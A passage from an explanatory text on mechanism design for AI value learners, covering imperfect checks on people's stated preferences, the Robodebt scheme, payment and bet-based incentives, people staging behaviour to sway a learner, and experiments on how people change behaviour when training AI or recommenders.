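A perfect check has q = 1 and a = 0, which gives the earlier rate of four in nine. With q = 0.8 and a = 0.1, the learner has to check about 60% of statements. With q = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the formula gives 114%, so no rate is high enough. Even if the learner checked every statement, Ana would lose less on average by lying (4.5) than by being honest (5).

An inaccurate check can still deter misreporting if the penalty lasts long enough, as long as the check flags lies more often than it flags true statements. The table shows the same calculation for a learner that drops a flagged person's statements for several days.

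| Days dropped | Rate if q = 0.8, a = 0.1 | Honest Ana's average extra loss | Rate if q = 0.5, a = 0.2 | Honest Ana's average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.30 | Impossible | – |
| 5 | 19% | 0.48 | 42% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 5.5% | 0.55 | 12.5% | 2.5 |

When checks make mistakes, a harsher penalty still reduces the amount of checking needed, but it increases the average loss to honest people, who were never penalised when checks were perfect. With the better check, lengthening the penalty from one day to twenty cuts the share of honest statements that are penalised from 6% to about 0.5%. But each penalty lasts twenty times as long, so the average loss to an honest person nearly doubles.

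### Penalties for people who told the truth

If the checking rate deters all lying, every alarm is false. At the 60% rate, the learner drops 6% of Ana's statements, though all of them are honest. It can't start keeping the statements it flags, because lying would benefit her again as soon as she noticed. The earlier worry was that a learner might keep a liar's flagged statements for the good of the office. There is a much better reason to keep them when the person has almost certainly done nothing wrong, and staff who understood the rule would probably want the learner to do so.

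In practice a few people will lie anyway. Suppose 5% of statements are lies and the learner checks 1,000 statements with the better check. It catches 40 of the 50 lies but also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest statements, so 70% of the people it flags told the truth. With the poorer check, 88% of those flagged told the truth. Better deterrence raises this share further. If only 1% of statements are lies, even the better check flags about 12 honest people for every liar.

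A designer might therefore want the learner to penalise people only when they are more likely than not to have lied. If 5% of statements are false and q = 0.8, the learner could penalise someone under this rule only if the false-alarm rate were below about 4%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would never penalise anyone, so everyone could lie safely.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose the learner penalises Ana only when two checks of the better kind both flag her. Of the statements it checks, it then catches 64% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It has to start a check on 70% of statements instead of 60%, but it penalises only 0.7% of honest statements instead of 6%.

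Mistakes in checks against behavioural records are unlikely to be independent of each other. A night worker whose home is cold every evening because they are at work will fail a second check for the same reason as the first.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits, made this kind of mistake on a national scale. It compared the earnings that recipients had declared to the welfare agency each fortnight with income records from the tax office, which usually covered a whole year. It spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than what someone had declared, the government demanded money back unless the person could show that the calculation was wrong.

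Suppose someone spends half the year on benefits with no earnings, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Their income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully declared no earnings while they were out of work, but the average makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the scheme would wrongly calculate a debt of A$6,500.

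The conclusion could be wrong even if the tax records were accurate. The errors were also systematic. Averaging income over the year does little harm to people with steady wages, but it misjudges people with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of the year. Repeating the same comparison would have flagged the same people.

According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), the robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money between 2015 and 2019. Some fell deep into debt or went without food, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, or A$3,800 each on average. This adds to a A$112 million settlement agreed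 before a royal commission uncovered new information about the scheme. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News reported in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* that the government also planned a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests.

A value learner could easily make the same error with thermostat readings. If Ana keeps her home at 22 degrees for twelve hours a day and at 16 while she is asleep or out, the readings average 19, and a learner that looks only at the average will doubt her when she truthfully says she prefers 22. She would also find it harder to prove her case than the benefit recipients, who could in principle find old payslips, because she has no comparable record of her preferences.

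### When small lies are hard to catch

So far q has been a single number, but large lies are easier to detect from a record than small ones. Suppose the learner applies the earlier check, which accepts a gap of up to about 3 degrees between home and office temperatures and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. The learner checks every statement and drops anyone flagged, and Ana doesn't know what her record shows. If she states 14, the check catches her 97% of the time. If she states 17, it catches her half the time, which is still enough to deter her. But if she states 18.7, it catches her only 13% of the time, and her average loss is 3.3, lower than the 4.25 she would expect from being honest.

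*Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) moves from partial verification, where each lie either always works or never does, to *probabilistic verification*, where a person can tell any lie but risks detection. The risk can depend on both the truth and the lie. In one example, a committee member ranks proposal B above A for strategic reasons, having once argued the opposite in a private email. The email might leak, and his ranking is riskier the more it contradicts what he has said elsewhere.

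Payments can provably make any decision rule truthful if every lie carries some risk of detection and the payments can be as large as necessary. Suppose no lie is worth more than €4 to Ana and every lie has at least a 1% chance of detection. Then it is enough to offer her a €400 payment that she forfeits if the learner catches her lying.

Honest people never fail the check in this model. If they sometimes do, the payment still works as long as each lie fails at least one percentage point more often than the truth. But the night worker may be more likely to fail by telling the truth, because the record contradicts their honest claim to like a warm room and matches a false claim to like the cold. A large payment for passing would push this person into lying, and raising the payment would strengthen that incentive.

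In *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) looked for rules that make honesty safe even for people who can't reason through what others might do, which is a stronger requirement than ordinary incentive compatibility. Their checking device can be faulty. For example, a GPS logger might expose a false address only if that address is further from the true one than the logger's margin of error. If the designer can check everyone and set fines freely, such rules exist for any decision, and very high fines keep the average number of checks constant however many people take part. But they doubt that anyone could enforce fines that large. They also found that when some people can't be checked, the number of checks in one problem about funding a public project must grow in proportion to the number of people.

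### Choosing the right test

A learner often has several imperfect tests and must decide which to use. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, a person makes a claim, the learner picks a pass–fail test, and the chance of passing depends on the person's type.

Suppose Ana claims to prefer 20 degrees. The learner could give her a questionnaire, which people who really prefer 20 pass 80% of the time and everyone else passes 60% of the time. Or it could give her a week in a private room, a test that honest people pass 90% of the time and everyone else passes 30% of the time. The room is the better test for this claim because the learner can use it to match the questionnaire's pass rate for honest people while passing fewer of the others. If it randomly fails one in nine of those who pass the room test, honest people pass 80% of the time and the others pass only about 27% of the time.

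Ball and Kattwinkel call a test *most discerning* for a type if it can replace every other test in this way. If each type has one, the learner can always use that test when someone claims to be that type, and a single table of pass rates describes everything the checks can do. When honest people always pass, the chance that type 1 passes as type 3 must be at least the chance that type 1 passes as type 2 multiplied by the chance that type 2 passes as type 3. If every chance is 0 or 1, this requirement is Green and Laffont's nested range condition.

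The 3-degree tolerance fails the more general version of the condition, which allows for false alarms. Someone at 22 passes as 20 about 75% of the time, and someone at 20 passes as 18 at the same rate. The product of these rates is 56%. The condition requires someone at 22 to pass as 18 at least 59% of the time, but they pass only 26% of the time. A learner with this check may therefore do better by sometimes testing a claim of 20 as if it were a claim of 18, much as the thermostat company's customers had to prove one temperature while claiming another.

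Where the condition holds, we can use the model to calculate how much a better check is worth. Ball and Kattwinkel apply it to a seller who can partly verify what a buyer would pay. Suppose a heater costs nothing to supply and is worth anything from €0 to €100 to each buyer, with all values equally likely. A buyer passes the check 61% of the time when understating their value by €10, and 37% of the time when understating it by €20. Buyers who fail don't get the heater and pay nothing.

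| | No check | Imperfect check | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who get a heater | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Price for someone who values it at €50 | €50 | €34 | €50 |
| Price for someone who values it at €100 | €50 | €80 | €100 |
| Seller's average profit per person | €25 | €36 | €50 |
| Buyers' average gain per person | €12.50 | €12.10 | €0 |

As the check improves, the outcome moves smoothly from a single price for everyone to *full extraction*, where the seller charges each buyer the full amount the purchase is worth to them. Buyers as a group lose almost nothing under the imperfect check, because more of them can afford a heater, but a perfect check leaves them with no gain. A check can therefore make honesty the best choice without making people better off, which matters if a shopping assistant does its checking on behalf of the shop.

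These prices also rely on honest buyers always passing. A check with false alarms would turn some of them away.

### Betting on the record

A pass–fail check penalises some honest people by mistake. A learner that can use money can avoid this, at least on average, by offering people a bet on what the record will show.

Suppose warmth is worth either €10 or €40 a month to each member of staff, and the learner wants to pay a heating allowance of the same amount. Someone at €10 gains €30 by claiming €40. Heating bills are high in 70% of months for people at €40 and in 40% of months for people at €10. Assume still that nobody changes their heating to influence the result. The learner requires anyone who claims €40 to accept a bet that pays them €30 if the next bill is high and costs them €70 if it is low. The average results are:

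- For someone at €40, 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 = €0.
- For someone at €10, 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 70 = −€30.

The bet removes the liar's gain and is fair for honest people. They lose €70 in three months out of ten, but their winnings in the other seven make up for it.

The gap between winning and losing has to be the gain from lying divided by the difference between the two probabilities, here €30/0.3 = €100. If the signal is weaker, the gap has to be larger. For example, if bills were high in 52% of months for one group and 48% for the other, the gap would have to be €750. An honest person would then win €360 or lose €390 at nearly even odds.

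The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea in the 1980s for auctions in which one bidder's value carries information about another's. Michael Riordan and David Sappington applied it to contracts in which a public signal arrives later. Sato and Shirakawa (2025) explain in *Allocating Common-Value Goods* that payments like these can make almost any allocation rule truthful and extract the entire surplus if the correlation is rich enough.

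Suppose a third group values warmth at €35 and has high bills in 55% of months. A bet that is fair for this group would need a gap of at least €167 between winning and losing to stop people who value warmth at €10 from claiming €35. But people who value it at €40 have high bills more often, so they would gain at least €25 on average from that bet and do better by claiming €35. To pay everyone the right amount, the learner would need a more detailed record, such as the exact size of each bill.

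Large stakes are the main practical obstacle. Someone short of money can't risk €390 to receive an allowance meant to help with heating. The probabilities also have to be right for each person. Someone who values warmth at €40 but works nights might have high bills in only 30% of months. The supposedly fair bet would then cost them €40 a month on average, and they would do better to claim €10.

Sato and Shirakawa consider burdens such as waiting time in place of payments. A conditional burden can discourage misreporting because people with different information expect to face it with different probabilities. Unlike a payment, though, it can't compensate anyone. In the allowance example, the learner could make people who claim €40 and have a low bill go through paperwork as unpleasant as losing €50. That deters people at €10, who would face it 60% of the time, but honest people at €40 would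 also bear an average burden equivalent to losing €15.

### Too good to be true

A correlated signal can still help without payments or burdens, though in a less intuitive way. *Allocation With Correlated Information* (Kattwinkel, 2020) studies a principal who can give an object to someone who always wants it. The person knows the object's value to them, the principal knows the cost of giving it away, and the value and the cost are correlated.

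Say Ana always wants the office's spare heater, which is worth 20 or 40 to her with equal probability. Giving it to her costs her colleagues 10 or 35, and the learner knows which from sensors that Ana can't see. On cold days everybody needs heat, so the correlation is positive: when the heater is worth 40 to Ana, the cost is 35 eight times in ten, and when it is worth 20, the cost is 10 eight times in ten. The learner would like to refuse only when the heater is worth 20 and costs 35, but then Ana would always claim 40. The best it can do is this:

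| | Cost is 10 | Cost is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana claims 40 | Gets the heater 3 times in 4 | Always gets it |
| Ana claims 20 | Always gets it | Never gets it |

If the heater is worth 20 to her, she gets it 80% of the time whichever claim she makes, so she has no reason to lie. If it is worth 40, she gets it 95% of the time when she tells the truth and 20% of the time when she lies. The average net benefit is 8.25, compared with 7.5 if the learner ignores her claims and 9 if it knows what the heater is worth to her.

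The learner holds back in the most valuable case, when Ana needs the heater badly and nobody else does. It does so because that combination is rare among honest claims and common among false ones.

A designer who knows that a record is correlated with people's preferences also needs to know the sign of the correlation before deciding whether to ask them anything. If Ana needed the heater most when her colleagues needed it least, Kattwinkel's result is that the learner should look only at the cost and ignore what she says.

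What the record is about also matters. *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (2022) examines two people with opposite interests and a principal who decides which of them gets an object and can't use payments. If the principal may also give the object to neither, listening to them can help only when the value of giving it to one depends on what the other knows. Correlation between their information doesn't make this possible. In the heater example, the sensors are useful because they reveal the burden on Ana's colleagues. If that burden were fixed and the sensors only hinted at Ana's own need, the learner could do just as well by reading the sensors without asking her.

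Another weakness of the heater rule is that it depends on secrecy. If Ana could see the sensors, she would claim 40 whenever the cost was 35 and 20 whenever it was 10, and she would always get the heater.

A learner that can also pay for an accurate check doesn't need to keep its free signal secret. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) found in *Costless Information and Costly Verification* that the best rule is to grant a request outright if the signal is favourable enough. Otherwise the learner refuses, but the person can appeal, and every appeal leads to a check. The learner does as well as if the signal were public.

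Suppose Ana asks for Saturday heating. Heating an empty office wastes €20, and a check costs €5. If a share π of requests from people with records like hers is justified, granting them all wastes an average of €20(1 − π) per request. Refusing them all and checking appeals costs an average of €5π per request, because only people with justified requests will appeal. The learner should therefore grant the request outright if π is at least 80%.

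Under this rule, an unfavourable record leads to a closer look rather than straight to a penalty. That protects honest people only if the check on appeal is accurate and easy to go through, and searching for years-old payslips is not easy. Even with a good appeal process, the burden falls unevenly. The night worker will have to appeal after every check because their record will always look wrong.

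## What if people stage the behaviour that is being checked?

If Ana finds out that the office learner reads her home thermostat, she can turn it down. This is *staging*, which means changing one's behaviour so that the record supports a false statement. A more accurate thermostat would not help, because her home really is at 17 degrees. The learner's only protection is that Ana would have to live in a home colder than she likes.

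### Performing for a robot

In an assistance game with one person, that person has no reason to stage their behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues studied what happens when several people with different tastes share one robot. Each person first does a task while the robot watches. The robot then infers what they all want and acts to maximise the sum of their rewards.

They tried to manipulate a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from behaviour. It pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for a reward that would lead the robot to visit each kind of place as often as the demonstrators did on average. People can therefore manipulate it the same way they would manipulate an average. Each person multiplies the result they want by the number of people, then subtracts the total of what the others demonstrate. Ana calculated her false 14 this way, as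 three times her ideal of 20 minus her colleagues' total of 46.

The experiment used a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features, and each of two people gave a single demonstration. The second person liked the first two features and didn't care about the third. They did best by behaving naturally when the first person cared only about the first feature, but when the first person cared only about the third, they did better by taking a route they would never have chosen alone. In their second 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best such route in polynomial time, so we can't rely on people finding it too complicated to lie.

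Demonstrations that have no consequences of their own are just another kind of vote, so Gibbard's results apply to them. Outside a simulation, though, demonstrations usually have consequences. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism *collegial* if people get enough of their reward from their own actions to make honest demonstrations worthwhile.

### How cold Ana would keep her home

Suppose the learner accepts a stated ideal only if Ana lives at that temperature. Her loss at home is the squared distance from 20, and the office matters r times as much to her as home. If she states s and her colleagues honestly state 23, her total loss is

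(s − 20)² + r((s + 46)/3 − 20)².

This is lowest when she understates her ideal by 6r/(9 + r) degrees.

| How much the office matters (r) | Ana states and lives at | Office | Her loss if honest | Her loss if she stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 | 17 | 21 | 36 | 18 |
| 45 | 15 | 20.3 | 180 | 30 |

Without the record, Ana would state 14 in every row. The record makes her lie much smaller if she cares about her home, but it never eliminates it. She loses only 0.01 by living a tenth of a degree too cold, and doing so also cools the office by a thirtieth of a degree, which is worth about 0.13 to her when r = 1. A small enough lie always gains her more at the office than it loses her at home.

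That changes if her thermostat moves only in whole degrees. The smallest lie then costs 1 and saves her 1.22r, so honesty is her best choice if r is below about 0.82. If r is below 0.39, it is her best choice whatever her colleagues state.

Small changes in behaviour can also defeat the consistency tests that economists apply to purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes how a radar can hide what it is optimising by giving up a little performance, so that its choices only just pass one of these, Afriat's test.

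### When honesty is always worthwhile

The thermostat with whole degrees illustrates the main theorem on collegial mechanisms. Fickinger and colleagues write β for the weight a person puts on their own demonstration relative to the robot's later actions, so β corresponds to 1/r in the office example. They state that if rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, β > M is enough to protect every mechanism from manipulation. Someone who demonstrates dishonestly loses at least one unit of reward, weighted by β, and the robot's later actions can't give back more than M.

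This bound is right for a single choice but too low for longer tasks. M is the most a person can get from one step, so a robot that takes T steps can give them up to T × M. If M = 1 and the task has 40 steps, β = 2 satisfies the stated condition, but a person could lose 2 by giving up one unit in the demonstration and gain as much as 40 from the robot. The condition should be β > T × M. Even then, a person with two equally good demonstrations can choose between them strategically without losing anything.

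When rewards needn't be whole numbers, the bound becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. This gap stops small lies. If Ana can set a dial to any temperature, γ is zero and no finite β is enough. In tasks with several steps, γ is the gap between the best whole demonstration and the next best, which can be much smaller than the gap between single rewards.

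In a gridworld simulation, the person who had been manipulating the robot became honest once β exceeded about 100, and the robot's route then served the two people much better. This threshold for β can't be compared directly with M, because the simulation scored the robot's behaviour by a squared distance rather than by the person's reward.

A smaller β can still help. Suppose three people vote on three ways to spend some money, with ties broken at random, and each person's values for the options add up to 1. Ana's values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and her colleagues split their votes between her second and third choices. If she votes for her favourite, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice gets her 0.4, so she gains about 0.07 by lying.

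Now suppose people vote by trying out an option themselves, and the trial matters as much to them as the group's decision (β = 1). Ana would lose 0.1 by trying her second choice instead of her favourite, so she votes honestly. She would still lie if her values were 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, because she would then lose only 0.05 in the trial and gain 0.12 from the better result. Fickinger and colleagues found that one-third of all possible sets of values give a person a reason to lie in the ordinary vote, compared with one-ninth when β = 1.

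The learner can deter lying by asking for more demonstrations. In Fickinger and colleagues' first paper, each person repeatedly chooses among options, and the learner, a robot, counts their most frequent choice as their vote. To pass off another option as their favourite, people have to give up the real one at least half the time. If their favourite is worth at most 1 and beats every other option by more than 0.1, more than 20 rounds are enough to remove the incentive to lie. This assumes the robot acts only once afterwards. If it acts a thousand times, the same argument requires more than 20,000 rounds.

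Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users taught to make racist comments in less than a day. They argue that Tay wouldn't have learned to do this from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That is plausible, but people also hide harmless opinions from their employers. A record of behaviour that has serious consequences for people may show what they want others to see, which is a different problem from lying to the learner.

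Honest demonstrations may not tell the learner enough either. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that rewards people only for options they haven't chosen before. Impatient people will choose their favourites first, which reveals how they rank all the options. The best possible total value is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what this procedure achieves on average, where M is now the number of options.

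### When exaggeration cancels out

Ana's colleagues can also stage their behaviour, by overheating their homes. Suppose all three care three times as much about the office as about home, and they keep adjusting until nobody can gain by changing. Ana ends up keeping her home at 18 degrees, and her colleagues keep theirs at 24. The office is then at 22, the average of their true ideals.

If t is a person's ideal and A is the office temperature, that person's best statement is t + (r/3)(t − A). When r is the same for everyone, the exaggerations add up to zero if A is the honest average, so the office settles there. If Ana's ideal were 18 instead of 20, the office would settle at 21.3, again the honest average. Without a record, it would end up at 22 in both cases. A learner that knows r can also work backwards from the 18 Ana states to her ideal of 20. But if it also used that ideal to set the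 meeting room's temperature, she would have more reason to exaggerate.

The staff get this accuracy by keeping their homes too cold or too hot. Their total loss at home is 2r²/3, which is 6 when r = 3. The median would raise the total office loss from 6 to 9, but everyone could be comfortable at home. Once r exceeds 4.5, the staff are better off with the median and no record.

Averaging gives the right temperature here only because people exaggerate, so a learner that insisted on honest statements couldn't use it. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, showed when a designer can safely consider only truthful rules even though people can misreport by spending effort or money. Partial verification is the limiting case in which each lie either requires neither or is impossible.

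Kephart (2017), in a thesis with the same title, gives the example of a buyer who wants to accept fresh or decent produce and reject rotten produce. A sale is worth 20 to the seller. Dyes and scents can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, or rotten produce look fresh for 30. If the buyer accepts anything that looks decent, the seller will disguise rotten produce and still gain 10. The buyer should therefore accept only produce that looks fresh. Sellers of decent produce will then pay 10 to make it look fresh, but doing the same with rotten produce would cost more than the sale is worth.

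The rule works because going from rotten to fresh in one step costs more than the two smaller steps combined. If no direct lie costs more than a chain of smaller ones, and the designer can use payments, truthful rules can achieve everything that other rules can. When each lie is either free or impossible, this condition on costs becomes the nested range condition. Squared discomfort violates the condition on costs, because a two-degree lie causes Ana 4 units of discomfort, while two one-degree lies would cause only 2 in total. Without payments, the requirement is much stricter. If people can tell any lie at a finite cost, all of a person's possible lies must cost that person the same.

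The learner could instead ask Ana for her true ideal and then tell her what temperature to keep at home, much as Strausz's version of the rule for private offices requires a claim and then a proof. This wouldn't make Ana's home any warmer, and Kephart points out that it also doesn't help the designer find out which costly signal each type should send.

### When staging is easier for some people

The exaggerations stop cancelling out when some people mind a cold home less than others. Suppose Ana spends most evenings out, so the office matters nine times as much to her as her home, while the two matter equally to her colleagues. She will now state 16.4 and her colleagues 23.6, and the office will settle at 21.2. In effect, the learner gives each person's ideal a weight of 3 + r, where r is how many times as much the office matters to them as their home. Ana's ideal gets a weight of 12 and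 each colleague's gets 4, so the person least bothered by a cold home has the most influence.

If the learner knew how much each person cared about their home, it could still work out their ideal temperature. If it doesn't know this, Ana's 16.4 could come from someone who likes 20 degrees and is rarely home, or from someone who likes 17.6 and cares about home and office equally.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers a decision-maker who relies on data that people can manipulate. People differ in their natural behaviour, which the decision-maker wants to know, and in how readily they game the system. The more the decision depends on the data, the more people manipulate it.

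Suppose an employer wants each person's heating allowance to match their normal heating bill, and normal bills vary with a standard deviation of €10. If the allowance rose by a full euro for every extra euro on the bill, people would waste heat to push their bills up. If everyone added the same amount, the employer could subtract it and pay everyone correctly. But suppose the added amounts vary with a standard deviation of €10, are unrelated to normal bills, and shrink in proportion if the allowance rises by less per extra euro. The employer's errors, even after subtracting the average added amount, are as follows.

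| Extra allowance per extra euro on the bill | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| €0 (everyone gets the same) | 100 |
| €0.59 | 29 |
| €0.68 | 32 |
| €1 | 100 |

A learner that regularly re-estimated the link between bills and needs would settle at a rate of €0.68. It would start at €1, then cut the rate to €0.50 because the bills had become less reliable. People would then waste less heat, so it would raise the rate to €0.80, then lower it to €0.61, and so on. At €0.68, the learner is making the best use of the bills it is given.

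Frankel and Kartik show that the rate should be below €0.68. Lowering it slightly makes the bills more informative, and the harm from underusing them is negligible at first. The best rate is €0.59. But people would then manipulate their bills so little that the learner could make more accurate decisions by raising the rate to €0.74. Its designers have to stop it from doing so, which may be hard to justify to anyone who sees it ignoring useful data. Frankel and Kartik count only the accuracy of the decision, and counting the wasted heat as well would favour an even lower rate.

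Showing people's behaviour to more observers can leave the existing ones less well informed, because it raises the stakes. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik found that as the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their ability to game the system and less about what they would naturally do. If Ana's landlord and insurer also started to read her thermostat, she might have so many reasons to adjust it that the office learner could no longer tell what temperature she likes.

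A learner could try to find out who is most likely to stage their behaviour. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) models agents who have the same rewards and basic costs of manipulation but differ in a number that scales those costs. It aims to identify the agents with the lowest number, who are the most willing to game. The learner could then treat those agents' records with caution, but would still not know what they want.

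### Patient people

Ana is also more willing to stage her behaviour the longer the result lasts. Suppose the learner reads her thermostat for one month and then uses what it learns for as long as she works at the office. One cold month at home then gets her many months in a cooler office. If home and office matter equally to her, and each month matters δ times as much as the one before, then r = δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ).

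With δ = 0.5, r is 1 and Ana understates her ideal by 0.6 degrees. With δ = 0.9 she understates it by 3 degrees, and with δ = 0.99 by 5.5, which is almost the full lie. Few people care only half as much about next month as about this one, so a short trial period gives the learner little protection. The learner could instead let each month's record affect only the following month's office temperature. That would keep r at or below 1, but the learner would have to monitor Ana's home for as long as she worked there.

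In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013), a seller repeatedly offers goods to the same buyer, who accepts or rejects each price. An ordinary learning algorithm lowers its price after rejections, so a patient buyer turns down good offers early on to get cheaper ones later. The buyer is staging a low valuation, and gives up those early purchases to do so.

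Amin and colleagues compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer. They define the buyer's horizon as the sum of the weights the buyer puts on each round. If the goods are worth between 0 and 1, then for any pricing algorithm, some buyer can make the seller's revenue fall short by at least one-twelfth of that horizon. Over 10,000 rounds, a buyer who doesn't discount the future can cost the seller at least 833. If the buyer values each round 1% less than the one before, the horizon is only about 100 and the lower bound on the loss is about 8.

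If a buyer values future purchases as much as present ones, the seller can do no better than repeat a good one-off sale and ignore the buyer's past behaviour. The seller can still soon get an accurate estimate of what the buyer would pay by setting prices at random, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But it can't profit from the estimate, because a buyer who expects the seller to use it will behave differently from the start.

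If buyers are impatient, the seller can do better by testing prices for a long time before using the results. A buyer who lies during the test gives up purchases now in return for lower prices later, which an impatient buyer values less. The seller must also leave enough time after the test to benefit from what it has learned.

The theorem is about a seller and a buyer with opposed interests, so it doesn't apply to a learner that uses Ana's record only to help her. A shopping assistant working for the shop is in the seller's position. A learner in a shared office is between the two. It can probably learn which days Ana comes in from years of observation, because she wants the office heated on those days. It should be much less confident about how cool she likes the office, because she has always known that it would weigh her answer against her colleagues' preferences.

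Questions that depend on earlier answers create the same temptation within a single session. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, describe an experimenter who offers someone a choice between a lottery and a sure sum, and raises the sum until the person takes it. The experimenter then picks one of the person's choices at random and carries it out. People do better by holding out for a sum higher than the lottery is worth to them, because they may then get that higher sum.

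The experimenter can correct for this because people who are more willing to take risks always wait for a larger sum, so each stopping point corresponds to one attitude to risk. As in the office, this works only if people differ in a single respect. Echenique and Prasad also found a payment that depends only on the person's final decision and makes honesty the best choice throughout. The experimenter can then halve the range of possible values with each question, and needs about seven questions to find, to the nearest cent, how much someone values a one-dollar lottery. For more general preferences, though, the number of questions their method needs to keep people honest can grow exponentially with the number of things the experimenter wants to know.

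## Does checking reduce misreporting in practice?

The best evidence that checking works comes from income tax, where people rarely hide income that someone else has already reported to the tax office. The evidence on preferences is less direct, because researchers have mostly studied whether people change their behaviour once they know a system is learning from it. They do, though not always for the selfish reasons the theory of staging assumes.

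### Turning down money to teach an AI

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Some participants learned that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. In five experiments, these participants changed their answers to make the AI fairer, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

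The same team had described two experiments of this kind a year earlier. For the first, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) analyses the answers of 213 people, who each received 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The 110 people who thought they were training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the other 103 did. The two groups treated higher offers alike.

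Rejecting an offer cost very little. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. They also expected to meet the AI in a later session, where the bonus would be 15%. Someone who taught it to offer $5 instead of $3 could gain 30 cents from a single round of that session. Self-interest could therefore explain the first experiment's results. But in the second experiment, some participants trained an AI that only other people would meet, and they also gave up money to make it fairer.

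A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), separated fairness from self-interest more clearly by having the AI learn to respond to proposals instead of making them. A participant who cared only about money and expected to make proposals to the AI later should have accepted every low offer, because doing so would have earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers.

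This makes it harder for a learner to infer people's true preferences from staged behaviour, because the inference depends on what people were trying to achieve. A learner that assumed these participants wanted as much money as possible would have corrected for a distortion that, on average, they weren't introducing. The participants may not have had a plan at all. Kool told WashU that they might not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

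The people who had trained an AI also kept up their new behaviour when Treiman and colleagues invited them back to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train one. The researchers think it had become a habit. If so, once observation by an AI has changed how people behave, telling them that it has stopped isn't enough to get a record of their undisturbed behaviour.

### Liking songs for the algorithm's benefit

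People also adjust their behaviour when they expect the system to serve them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person had two five-minute sessions with randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told a third group nothing about the algorithm.

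People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, slightly more than these averages imply. Much of the gap comes from the second group rating fewer songs. Compared with people who learned nothing about the algorithm, that group rated about three fewer songs and the first group about three more.

People who thought their listening time counted didn't listen to songs for longer or shorter on average. They may have varied their listening times more, listening longer to songs they wanted the algorithm to register, but the evidence for this is weak. A smaller effect on listening time than on likes is roughly what one would expect if people stage whatever is easiest, since a like takes one click and a longer listen uses up part of a five-minute session.

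The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants rated 3.6 more songs, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for almost a fifth less time. They seem to have hurried through the music to give the algorithm more information.

One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people rate songs to get better recommendations, learning that ratings count should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people already believe likes are the best way to influence an algorithm, and so use them more whenever they expect recommendations. Some participants may also have done what the instructions seemed to call for. But skips and clicks on the player's controls also increased, and nobody had mentioned those,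 so this can't explain everything.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others held back likes for songs they enjoyed, to avoid a feed full of the same artist, or browsed privately so that a passing curiosity wouldn't affect their recommendations.

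A learner that compared these people's statements with their records would find many mismatches. The punk fan would truthfully say they dislike the song, but their record would show a like. Penalising them would make no sense, since they were using the only buttons they had to tell the algorithm what they wanted.

### What it costs to fake a phone record

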